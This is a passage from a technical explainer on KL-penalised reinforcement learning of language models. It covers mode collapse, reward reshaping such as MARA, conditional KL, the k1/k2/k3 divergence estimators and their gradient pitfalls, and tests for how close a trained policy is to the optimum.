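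Training can fail to reach π* because the model cannot represent it. Dymetman compares two policies on a problem with five possible responses, three of them correct. The first is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the reference's ratios among the correct answers. The second is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. With the paper's numbers, the second has the higher J whenever β is below about 0.064. The filtered model beats both, but if the trained model cannot represent it, a small β favours the available policy with the highest success rate, however little its answers vary.

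In a small experiment, the responses are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy's distribution for each token depends only on the token before it, so the last token cannot depend directly on the first. The policy can still produce correct sequences by repeating one token. At β = 0.2 the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would put about 49% on the other six correct sequences.

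Dymetman correctly points out that the same restricted model can get much closer to the filtered model if trained on a different divergence. But the policy that minimises the reversed divergence from the filtered model is correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the trainer values variety.

Collapse also occurred in this experiment when the policy could represent the filtered model exactly. When training started from the reference with a very small β, the first updates raised the success rate so steeply that the policy settled on one answer before it could spread out. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. This supports lowering β gradually, although *SAGE* (2026) reports that weakening the penalty in any of the usual ways, including on a schedule, often makes training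 unstable.

Sampling noise is another cause of entropy loss. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a model on its own samples, giving every sample the same reward, so the average update was zero. The policy's entropy still fell over the long run, including when every reward was −1. They prove that zero-mean noise lowers the expected entropy if entropy is concave along the updates, meaning that a random step loses more entropy in one direction than it gains in the other. These runs had no KL penalty. With one, the exact optimum for a constant reward is π0, so the objective cannot cause this kind of loss.

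*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, under idealised learning dynamics, and proposes scaling rewards by the inverse of an outcome's probability. This explanation fits graded rewards better than ties, because reward alone does not favour one tied answer over another.

### Changing the reward to equalise good answers

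If the trainer wants the target to be more even than the reference, the reward has to change. The method of GX-Chen and colleagues, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold τ for a good response and picks as an anchor z the good response with the highest reference probability. Every response below the threshold keeps its reward. Every good response y gets

r(z) + β(log π0(z) − log π0(y)).

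Substituting this reward into the formula for π* cancels π0(y), so all good responses have the same target probability as the anchor. Suppose B and C pass, A fails, β = 0.1, and B is the anchor. C's reward rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 ln 5 = 1.16, and the target changes from 83% B and 17% C to 50% each. In training, the method chooses the anchor from each batch of samples, which takes only a few extra lines of code. The bound still holds, but for the new reward, which changes V.

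On the task of writing 1 or 2, many runs with MARA gave the two answers almost equally often, with no loss of correctness. The authors also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts, using a learned reward model, and tested it on creative questions:

| Method | Training reward | Reward from a different model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
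| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

RLOO, the closest baseline, compares each response with the average of the others in its group. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so the improvement with the usual KL penalty is too small to distinguish from noise, and only the version with the reversed penalty is clearly better. MARA scored no higher than RLOO on a measure of variety in meaning.

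In drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules and a simulation scores them, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method, averaged over five runs. The number of broadly different molecular structures was about the same or slightly lower.

MARA depends on the checker more than ordinary training does. A checker that reads only the final answer will pass a garbled derivation that happens to end correctly, and there are far more garbled derivations than clear ones. The exact MARA target gives each garbled derivation that passes the same probability as the anchor, because the method cancels the reference probability that would have kept it rare. This is the same problem described earlier for an entropy bonus, but limited to responses that pass. The optimum itself offers no protection against such text, though in practice the model rarely samples it early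 in training, which offers some.

### Penalising changes only among correct answers

With a pass-or-fail reward, the divergence from the reference policy has three parts, which come from changes in the success rate, in the relative probabilities of correct answers, and in the relative probabilities of incorrect answers. The policy can't raise its success rate above the reference's without the first part. The second measures lost or altered variety among correct answers, and the ordinary KL penalty applies to it as well as to the first.

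Huang and colleagues propose conditional KL, which penalises only changes in the relative probabilities of correct responses. For each group of sampled responses, their method measures how much more probable each correct response is than under the reference policy, and compares this gain with the average for the correct responses in the group. It penalises responses that gained more than the average and rewards those that gained less.

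Under the new penalty, the filtered model scores 1, the highest possible, for any β above zero, because it always succeeds and keeps the ratios intact. Under the ordinary penalty with β = 0.3 and p = 10%, the best policy succeeds only 76% of the time. V is no longer the highest achievable score, because the new penalty is not β KL(π‖π0).

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH. Conditional KL with a coefficient of 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as ordinary KL with a coefficient of 0.3, and its accuracy was consistently higher over 20 passes through the data. The runs without any penalty did better on test sets similar to MATH but collapsed on Apex2025, a much harder set. These results come from one small model and one random seed. Conditional KL also does not constrain the policy on the hardest prompts, where a group contains fewer than two correct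 answers.

The same paper has a useful warning about measuring diversity by total entropy. Entropy splits by correctness into

entropy(π) = h(μ) + μ × entropy(correct) + (1 − μ) × entropy(incorrect),

where h(μ) is the entropy of the pass-or-fail outcome itself and is at most 0.69 nats. In their runs, incorrect answers were usually several times as varied as correct ones. Suppose the two entropies are 300 and 100 nats. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% without touching either one reduces the total from about 260 to about 140. A trainer who watched only the total would see a collapse where the model had merely stopped making mistakes.

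### What the reference rules out and what it makes expensive

A response with zero probability under π0 stays at zero under π*, as the support condition requires. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, show that an entropy bonus doesn't change this. With a bonus of η times the entropy of π, the target becomes proportional to

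π0(y)^(β/(β+η)) exp(r(y)/(β+η)).

The bonus leaves responses with zero reference probability at zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero, but it makes a large difference for rare responses. If η = β, the exponent is a half, so a reference probability of one in a million enters the formula as one in a thousand. The divisor also doubles, so the reward counts for less.

Deng and colleagues blame the usual KL penalty for keeping trained models within what the base model could already do. Their alternative, RAPO, reverses the penalty, flattens the reference where rewards are low, and periodically resets the reference to the current policy. They tested Qwen2.5-7B with 1,024 attempts per problem on two years of AIME, including the subset that the base model never solved:

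| Method | 2024, unsolved subset | 2025, unsolved subset |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the usual KL | 25% | 17% |
| Reversed KL only | 20% | 22% |
| Full RAPO | 35% | 48% |

The first row is evidence against their diagnosis. Ordinary KL-penalised training solved some problems that the base model had failed 1,024 times, so it could find correct responses that were absent from those samples. Reversing the penalty made little difference by itself, and the gain appeared only with the other changes. The subsets are also tiny, since the base model's scores on the full tests imply at most six unsolved problems in 2024 and ten in 2025.

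A reference policy can also be too confident even if its probability density never reaches zero. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference policy was a neural network trained to imitate an expert. The network output a normal distribution over movements, and its standard deviation shrank towards zero in situations the expert had never met, where it should have been least certain. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and means 1 apart is 1/(2s²), which is 0.5 at s = 1, 50 at s = 0.1 and 5,000 at s = 0.01. The gradient grows in the same way, and learning became slow and unstable.

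Setting a minimum standard deviation stops the explosion, but the penalty still pulls the robot towards a bad guess. Rudner and colleagues fixed this by using a reference policy whose uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations.

Language models have a milder version of this problem, because the penalty for a token grows only with the logarithm of 1/π0. A token with probability one in a million incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats. Still, heavy training on example answers can concentrate most of a reference's probability on one style. Suppose the toy reference gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001. At β = 1, V would fall from 0.869 to 0.050 and C's share of the target from 42% to 2%, and a better optimiser could not reverse either drop.

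Adding KL penalties against several references rules out any response that even one of them rules out, although *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proposes combining references partly to broaden a narrow one. The paper proves that a weighted sum of KL penalties, with weights adding up to 1, equals a single penalty against the references' normalised weighted geometric mean, plus a constant. A geometric mean is zero wherever any one of the references is zero, and small wherever any one is very small. Averaging the references' probabilities and penalising divergence from that mixture would instead allow any response that at least one reference can produce.

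### Resetting the reference

Some training runs replace the reference with the current policy every so often. Each round then has its own J and its own V, and both depend on where the previous round ended. Here is the toy case with β = 1, if every round reaches its optimum:

| Round | V for the round | Expected reward | KL from the previous policy | KL from the original π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
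| 1 | 0.869 | 1.549 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 2.254 | 2.745 | 0.490 | 2.367 |
| 3 | 2.895 | 2.970 | 0.075 | 2.893 |

As before, m rounds lead to the same target as the original reference with a coefficient of β/m. The average of the soft values over those rounds also equals V for the original reference at β/m. The three soft values in the table average 2.006, which is exactly V for the original reference at β = 1/3.

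The penalty computed in training shrinks to 0.075 in the third round, while the policy is already 2.893 nats from the original model and gives C 98.6% of the time. Someone monitoring only the current penalty would think the run was becoming more cautious. A J close to the third round's V shows only that the third round went well, because neither number includes the divergence that built up in the first two rounds.

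Song and Zhu measured how closely a real model follows this rule. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on two agent tasks, simplified so that they could estimate every choice probability by repeated sampling. In one task, the model chose which of eight safety tests to run next. Training ran for eight rounds with β = 0.375 and a new reference policy after each round. Perfect optimisation would have ended at an effective β of 0.375/8, or 0.047. After they fitted the effective β to the data, the measured changes in probability correlated with the theory's predictions at 0.76 on one task and 0.89 on the other. The fitted values were 3.0 and 3.5 times the ideal ones, which puts the final β at about 0.14 and 0.16. Each round had stopped well short of its optimum, so the policy stayed closer to the original model than the nominal coefficient implied.

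## Estimating the penalty and its gradient from samples

The KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate it from responses sampled from the model. They need an estimate of the divergence to monitor the run and an estimate of its gradient (the rate at which it changes with each of the model's parameters) to train the model. Several popular training programs estimate the divergence correctly on average but get its gradient wrong. A run that uses the wrong gradient no longer maximises J or approaches π*.

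### Three estimators

The usual estimators come from a blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of PPO. Each one takes a response y that the trained policy has written:

- k1 = log(π(y)/π0(y))
- k2 = ½ [log(π(y)/π0(y))]²
- k3 = π0(y)/π(y) − 1 + log(π(y)/π0(y))

The divergence is the average of k1 by definition, but a single value of k1 can be negative. k3 adds π0/π − 1 to k1. This term averages zero under π, so it leaves the average unchanged. It is a control variate, meant to cancel some of the noise, and it also ensures that k3 is never negative. k2 has a different average, which is close to the divergence only when π is close to π0.

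For the target distribution in the three-response example, with β = 1, the values are:

| Response | Probability under π* | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.294 | −0.869 | 0.377 | 0.515 |
| B | 0.285 | 0.131 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| C | 0.421 | 2.131 | 2.271 | 1.250 |
| Average | | 0.680 | 1.070 | 0.680 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.30 | 1.03 | 0.52 |

k1 and k3 both average 0.680, the exact divergence, and k3 is much less noisy. k2 is too high by more than half. At β = 10, where π* barely differs from π0, k2 averages 0.0032 and the true divergence is 0.0030.

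### How a correct average can give a wrong gradient

The parameters affect an average under π in two ways. They change how often the model writes each response, and they change the value of the estimator for a given response. So for any estimator k, the product rule gives

∇E_π[k(y)] = E_π[k(y) ∇log π(y)] + E_π[∇k(y)],

where ∇ stands for the gradient.

Code can subtract the penalty βk from the reward or add it to the loss, which is the quantity that the software differentiates in order to minimise it. Each choice produces only one of the two terms. If the penalty is in the reward, the training algorithm treats the result as a fixed score and multiplies it by ∇log π(y), which gives the first term. If the penalty is in the loss, the software produces only the second term, because it cannot differentiate through the random choice of a response. Early systems put k1 in the reward, and GRPO popularised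 putting k3 in the loss.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the second term for each estimator:

- For k1 it is the average of ∇log π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. A k1 loss adds noise and no penalty.
- For k2 it is the average of k1 ∇log π(y). This is the correct gradient of KL(π‖π0), although k2 itself has the wrong average.
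- For k3 it is the average of (1 − π0(y)/π(y)) ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π0‖π).

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derive the same results.

With k3 in the loss, training therefore maximises the expected reward minus β KL(π0‖π). The best policy for that objective is

π(y) = β π0(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example λ is 3.08, and the result is the policy found earlier for this divergence, with probabilities of 0.228, 0.120 and 0.652. This policy has an expected reward of 2.08 but a J of only 0.746, which is 0.123 below V, and more training would not close the gap.

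The k3 loss sometimes favours the best response less strongly than the intended penalty does. At β = 0.1, it leaves A with a probability of 2.3%, while the intended target leaves it with about one in a trillion. Under KL(π0‖π), a response's probability is inversely proportional to λ − r(y), so it falls far more slowly than an exponential as the reward decreases.

Tang and Munos call the regularising effect of k3 "incidental" because it comes entirely from the control variate. Multiplying the control variate by any constant c leaves the estimator's average unchanged but multiplies the penalty's gradient by c. At c = 0 the penalty vanishes. In the example, the noise at π* is lowest when c is about 1.29, so a trainer who tuned c to minimise noise would unintentionally raise the penalty by 29%.

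### Why k3 fails in the reward

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) also derives the first term. For k1, this term is the whole gradient, so using k1 in the reward is correct. For k3, it is the gradient of KL(π‖π0) minus the gradient of KL(π0‖π). The policy is therefore rewarded for increasing KL(π0‖π), which has no upper limit.

In the example, subtracting k1 from the rewards at π* gave all three responses a score of 0.869. A reached that score only because its k1 is negative. k3 is never negative, so subtracting it cannot raise A's score. The scores become −0.515 for A, 0.992 for B and 1.750 for C. As A becomes rarer, its k3 grows, which makes A rarer still. Even with exact averages, training from π0 ends at the policy that always gives C.

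| Estimator and place | Divergence that the average gradient penalises | Final policy (A, B, C) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(π‖π0) | 0.294, 0.285, 0.421 | 0.869 |
| k1 in the loss | None | 0, 0, 1 | 0.004 |
| k2 in the loss | KL(π‖π0) | 0.294, 0.285, 0.421 | 0.869 |
| k3 in the loss | KL(π0‖π) | 0.228, 0.120, 0.652 | 0.746 |
| k3 in the reward | KL(π‖π0) − KL(π0‖π) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.004 |

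Putting the same estimator in both places supplies both terms of the product rule, so either k1 or k3 then gives the correct gradient.

Tang and Munos checked the loss results in simulations with 100 possible responses and random rewards, starting with four samples per update. With k3 in the loss, the policy stopped at a fixed distance from π* and approached the optimum for KL(π0‖π) instead. With the correct gradient, it ended closer to π* as the samples per update increased to 16 and then 64. In a separate test with no reward, where the only aim was to bring two distributions together, a k1 loss let them drift further apart.

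### The effect on later tokens

The calculations above treat a response as one action, but most programs compute a penalty for each token. The chain rule averages each token's divergence over prefixes sampled from π, so the choice of a token also affects the divergences at later tokens. Tang and Munos point out that differentiating each token's divergence separately ignores this effect, even if each of those gradients is correct.

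In the two-token version of the example, the model either hedges or starts an answer, and an answer then ends as B or C. Starting an answer adds 0.468 nats of divergence at the second token. A per-token loss omits this divergence when it adjusts the first token, so training makes the model start an answer 79% of the time instead of 71%, and J ends at 0.849 instead of 0.869. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the per-token loss's gradient for the first token omits the divergence at the other 999.

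The usual GRPO loss combines this omission with the k3 gradient. Tang and Munos note that the result is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses, nor even part of one, because the prefixes come from π while the tokens are effectively weighted by π0. The two errors happen to offset each other in the two-token example, but there is no reason to expect this in general. The policy in the example ends at 0.262, 0.272 and 0.466, with a J of 0.864, which is closer to the optimum than with either error alone.

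We can fix this by multiplying each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the response. The log ratios of earlier tokens contribute nothing on average, so leaving them out only reduces noise. Subtracting the total k1 of a response from its reward also gives the right gradient, with somewhat more noise.

Tang and Munos tested the difference by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, with the divergence as the only objective. A per-token k3 loss did little to reduce the divergence. The correct per-token gradient reduced it, and the whole-response gradient reduced it faster. Lowering the noise in the whole-response gradient did better still, whether by using the sum over later tokens or by subtracting the average log ratio of the other responses in the group.

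### Results from training runs

The errors matter less while the policy stays near the reference, because the two directions of KL divergence are then nearly equal. At β = 10 in the example, the two divergences are 0.0030 and 0.0029 nats, and the k3 loss leads to probabilities of 0.669, 0.264 and 0.067 instead of 0.671, 0.265 and 0.065. Tang and Munos suspect that this is why they saw so little difference in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with β = 0.001. For the same divergence, the k3 loss and the correct gradient reached about the same reward. The k1 loss needed the most divergence to reach a given reward.

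In a larger comparison, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same MATH problems, using RLOO with five responses per prompt and β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They then tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and, as out-of-domain tests, on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at some coefficients for Qwen and at every coefficient except 0.1 for Llama. The Qwen run at 0.1 is described as stable in the text but unstable in a caption. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as the theory predicts. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra noise caused the instability. Raising β increases this noise without restraining the policy, so raising it in response to drift makes matters worse.

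k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient, for both models. k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were stable, and k1 in the reward gave the better final models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantages over k3 in the loss were:

| Model | Mathematics | Physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

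The advantage holds in all four cells, but the larger gain is out of domain for Qwen and in domain for Llama, so the results don't show that a correct gradient helps mainly with unfamiliar tasks. In a shorter run with Qwen at β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues also put k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, and both versions beat k3 in the loss alone. Since k3 did well once it had the correct gradient, the problem was how the code used it.

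The reason the models improved is less clear. The comparison holds β fixed, but the same β does not restrain the policy equally in the two configurations. Performance fell as β rose in both, so one may have scored higher partly because its penalty was effectively weaker. Shah and colleagues measured a lower KL(π0‖π) with k3 in the loss, which fits this explanation, though a k3 loss also targets that divergence directly. They say that their measurements don't explain the difference in performance. Plotting accuracy against KL(π‖π0), as Tang and Munos did with reward, would separate the quality of the gradient from the strength of the penalty. In a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, a Qwen3 model did best with no penalty. The reason to use a correct gradient is therefore that it gives β the effect the trainer intended, though that effect does not always maximise test scores.

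*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for k2 from a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On Sudoku puzzles, a k2 penalty gave stable training and the highest reward. With k1 the reward fell to zero midway through training, and with k3 it stayed low. The penalty covers the whole response at once, and k3 can become very large in this setting because it contains an exponential of the log ratio. If a response is 20 nats less probable under the policy than under the reference, its k2 is 200 and its k3 is about 485 million.

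### Samples from an older policy

Large training runs often generate responses with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so that generation and training can proceed at the same time. The samples then come from π_old instead of π, so even k1 and k3 no longer have the right average. The standard correction multiplies each estimate by the importance ratio π(y)/π_old(y). Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO leaves this ratio out of its penalty.

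The ratio also corrects the gradient of a k3 loss, even when the samples are fresh. The ratio then equals 1, but its gradient is ∇log π(y), so differentiating the product of the ratio and k3 gives both terms of the product rule. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) applies this correction to each token. The report attributes unstable training to the uncorrected k3 loss when tokens have become much less likely than under the reference. For example, if a token's probability has fallen from 0.7 to one in a million, the gradient of the k3 loss gives a sample of that token a weight of about 700,000, while the correct k1 formula gives it a weight of about 13. The corrected loss still omits each token's effect on later tokens.

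Correcting the whole response would include that effect, but the ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable than under the old copy, the product is about 21,000, so a few responses can dominate a batch. Programs therefore usually correct each token separately, even though this introduces some bias.

None of the four configurations has a correct gradient in this setting, so Shah and colleagues compared them by experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where higher levels allow older samples. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10, where k1 in the reward again gave better final results than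 k3 in the loss. The penalty was thus useful here for keeping training stable on outdated data, which has little to do with the choice of target. Shah and colleagues mention that regularly resetting the reference can also close the gap between training with and without a penalty.

### A less noisy estimate

k1 and k3 use only the probability of the token that the model happened to pick, although the model computes probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every step. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use all of them. At each prefix of a sampled response, they compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, and then they add these up. Statisticians call this kind of replacement Rao–Blackwellisation. The average stays correct, the estimate can never be negative, and its variance is never higher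 than k1's. The additional computation is small compared with running the model.

In the two-token example at π*, the new estimate is 0.350 if the model hedges and 0.818 if it starts an answer. Its standard deviation is 0.21, compared with 1.30 for k1.

Amini and colleagues measured the noise on a GPT-2 model that they had trained to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts:

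| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation, one sample | Standard deviation, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| Exact next-token divergences | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Here k3 is much noisier than k1, the reverse of the result in the three-response example. Which estimator is noisier depends on whether training has made some common response very rare. Suppose a policy gives A and B 1% each and C 98%. The standard deviation is then 0.94 for k1 and 6.5 for k3, because a single A has a k3 of 65. The true divergence is 2.84, but a batch containing only C gives a k3 estimate of 2.03. In the film-review test, negative reviews were the common response that training made rare. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of k3 to numerical instability, but a shortage of very rare samples would also lower it.

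They also derive a gradient from the new estimate. It includes the effect of each prefix's probability on the later divergences, which simply differentiating the sum would miss. In five training runs with each method, the k1 gradient gave widely varying rewards and divergences, while the new gradient gave consistent ones. They then trained 18 models with each method, with β between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the new gradient. These experiments used a small model, GPT-2, and an easy reward, sentiment, but the guarantee about the estimate's variance doesn't depend on the model or the reward.

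### A checklist for reading an implementation

1. Find out whether the penalty is in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, k1 is the right choice. Neither k2 nor k3 can be negative, so in the reward both penalise a response for becoming rarer.

2. If the penalty is in the loss, look up which estimator the software differentiates. In the open-source library verl, the option "kl" means k1, "mse" means k2 and "low_var_kl" means k3, according to verl's *Config Explanation*. Adding a plus sign, as in "k3+", keeps the reported value but uses the gradient of k2. The GRPO trainer described in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* estimates the divergence with k3 at each token.

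3. See whether an importance ratio multiplies the penalty, and whether the software differentiates that ratio. A ratio that the code treats as a constant corrects for old samples but does not supply the missing part of the gradient.

4. Check which tokens contribute to each token's gradient. It should include the log ratios of all later tokens.

5. Check that the samples come from the distribution whose probabilities the code uses. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 is unbiased only for such samples. Generating text at a different temperature, or discarding unlikely tokens, breaks this condition unless the code adjusts the probabilities to match.

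6. Read the formulas for the direction of the divergence and ignore the names. Tang and Munos call KL(π0‖π) the reverse divergence, and Shah and colleagues call it the forward one.

7. If the code divides rewards by their standard deviation, see whether it subtracts the penalty before or after doing so. Subtracting it before the division keeps the balance between reward and penalty that β sets.

8. Don't take a sensible-looking KL curve as proof that the gradient is right. Code can log a correct estimate while training on a wrong gradient. Training with no reward and checking that the divergence falls will expose a k1 loss, but a k3 loss passes that test, because both directions of the divergence are zero at the same policy. The three-response example is a better test. With β = 1 and one token per response, a correct program should give C about 42% of the time, and one with k3 in the loss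 will give it about 65% of the time. The two-token version also tests for the effect on later tokens, since a correct program should start an answer about 71% of the time.

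## Checking how close a trained model is to the optimum

Even with a correct gradient, training can stop well short of π*. A trainer can estimate J by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the regularised reward, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)). But a J of 0.736 is nearly optimal if V is 0.74 and poor if V is 2, and V is hard to compute because it depends on every response the reference policy could give. The gap identity provides some tests that don't require V and others that use an estimate of it.

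### The regularised reward should be constant

As derived earlier, the regularised reward at π* equals V for every response. Under any other policy it equals V − β log(π(y)/π*(y)), so it is above V for responses that the policy gives too rarely and below V for those it gives too often. In the three-response example with β = 1, where V is 0.869:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Regularised rewards of A, B, C | Average (J) | Standard deviation | Gap |
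|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0, 1, 3 | 0.400 | 0.73 | 0.469 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.336, 0.818, 1.614 | 0.736 | 0.49 | 0.132 |
| 0.294, 0.285, 0.421 | 0.869, 0.869, 0.869 | 0.869 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 4.248, 4.219, 0.024 | 0.109 | 0.59 | 0.760 |

Computing a response's regularised reward takes only its reward score and its probabilities under the trained policy and the reference policy. If two responses to the same prompt have different regularised rewards, the policy is not optimal. The responses must share a prompt because V differs between prompts.

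The spread also gives a rough size for the gap. Near the optimum, the gap is about the variance of the regularised reward divided by 2β. For the second policy this gives 0.118, close to the true 0.132, but for the untrained policy it gives 0.27 instead of 0.469. The exact relation is

V = β log E_π[exp(regularised reward/β)],

which holds for any policy that gives every response some probability. A trainer can therefore estimate V from the policy's own samples, and the estimate is least noisy near the optimum, where the numbers being averaged are almost equal.

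The last policy in the table can pass this test without being optimal. If we draw twenty samples from it, there is about a two in three chance that all of them are C. Every C has a regularised reward of 0.024, so the spread is then zero and the policy looks optimal. Also scoring some responses from the reference policy reveals that it isn't, because 95% of those responses are A or B, which have regularised rewards above 4.

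### Turning the test into a training loss

A trainer can also minimise the squared deviation of the regularised reward from V:

[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)) − V]².

This equals β² times the square of log(π(y)/π*(y)), so it is zero for every response only when π = π*. Fawkes and Hartford (2026) show in *f-Trajectory Balance* that the minimum stays at π* whatever distribution the samples come from, provided that distribution covers every response π* can give. Training data can therefore come from old checkpoints, other models or people. When the samples come from the current policy, the average gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of J, for the same reason that k2 works in a loss.

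Several groups derived this loss in different ways. Trajectory balance comes from generative flow networks, which learn to build objects such as molecules with probability proportional to a given score. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, with π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) as the score. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, AGRO, on the fact that the optimal policy satisfies the same condition for every possible response. Cohen and colleagues derive Soft Policy Optimization from the link between policy and soft value that Choi and colleagues also use. At the end of a response, V plus β times the log ratio should equal the reward, which gives the same squared loss.

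The methods differ mainly in what they use for V:

| Method | Used in place of V |
|---|---|
| Soft Policy Optimization | An estimate from 800 reference responses per prompt, made before training |
| Trajectory balance and AGRO | The average regularised reward of a group of responses |
| *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* | A value computed from the model's own raw outputs at the first token |
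| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | The average reward of a group |

Averaging within a group turns the loss into the variance of the regularised reward, with no separate estimate of V. Kimi's substitute is simpler. Fawkes and Hartford point out that it matches the group average exactly while the policy equals the one that generated the data. The match fails as the policy moves. In the example, minimising the loss over reference samples with V fixed at the average reward, 0.40, gives probabilities of 0.41, 0.34 and 0.24, with a J of 0.797. At β = 0.1 the same procedure gives B 52% of the time, although the target almost always gives C. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) treats this substitution as a change to the objective. The substitution makes the policy updates in each round of training more conservative, which some trainers may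 want, but the result is no longer π*.

Cohen and colleagues compared their squared-residual method with PPO on competitive programming problems, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 100,000 steps with the same β, about 0.087. Their main runs used a cross-entropy version of the loss, though the squared version learned faster in shorter tests. The share of problems solved within ten attempts rose steadily with their method and fell somewhat with PPO. On single attempts, PPO solved 8.4%, while their method solved 6.0% with fresh samples only and 6.3% when half the data came from other sources, including human solutions. Their method trained 85% faster because the machines generating responses needed new weights less often.

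Both methods have the same optimum, so at least one of them, and probably both, had not reached it. At this β the target multiplies the odds of success by 100,000, so it would solve a problem 99% of the time if the reference solved it once in a thousand attempts. But the test problems were new, so the low scores also reflect generalisation.

Using data from other policies may slow training down even when the loss has the right minimum. Bartoldson and colleagues varied how often their trainer preferred the most recent samples when fine-tuning a small model to write summaries. Under a separate reward model, the summaries won 67% of comparisons when the frequency was 40%, 82% when it was 50% and 80% when it was 60%. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with old data. Its method, OAPL, matched a published coding model with about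 a third as many generated responses, while the model generating them lagged by up to 400 updates. OAPL measures divergence from that lagged model, so V changes each time the two models synchronise.

### Estimating V from reference samples

The direct way to estimate V is to draw N responses from π0, average exp(r/β), take the log and multiply by β. The average of the exponentials is unbiased, but its log is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality. In the example, the estimate from ten samples averages 0.738, while the true value is 0.869.

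Most of the error comes from the about 60% of ten-sample batches that contain no C, whose estimates average only 0.36. A trainer who compared one of these estimates with the J of π* would conclude that the policy had exceeded its upper bound.

Since C has a probability of 5%, a batch needs 59 samples for a 95% chance of containing at least one C. Estimating C's contribution accurately takes many more. At β = 1, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.73/√N, so reducing it to 0.05 takes about 1,200 samples.

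When β is small, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the batch contains the best response. At β = 0.1 the true V is 2.70. A batch of 59 responses with one C gives 2.59, and a batch with none gives about 0.87. Ritter and colleagues note that as β goes to zero, the estimate becomes the highest reward in the batch. If the best response is D from earlier, which π0 writes once in a million times, a batch needs about three million responses to have a 95% chance of including it.

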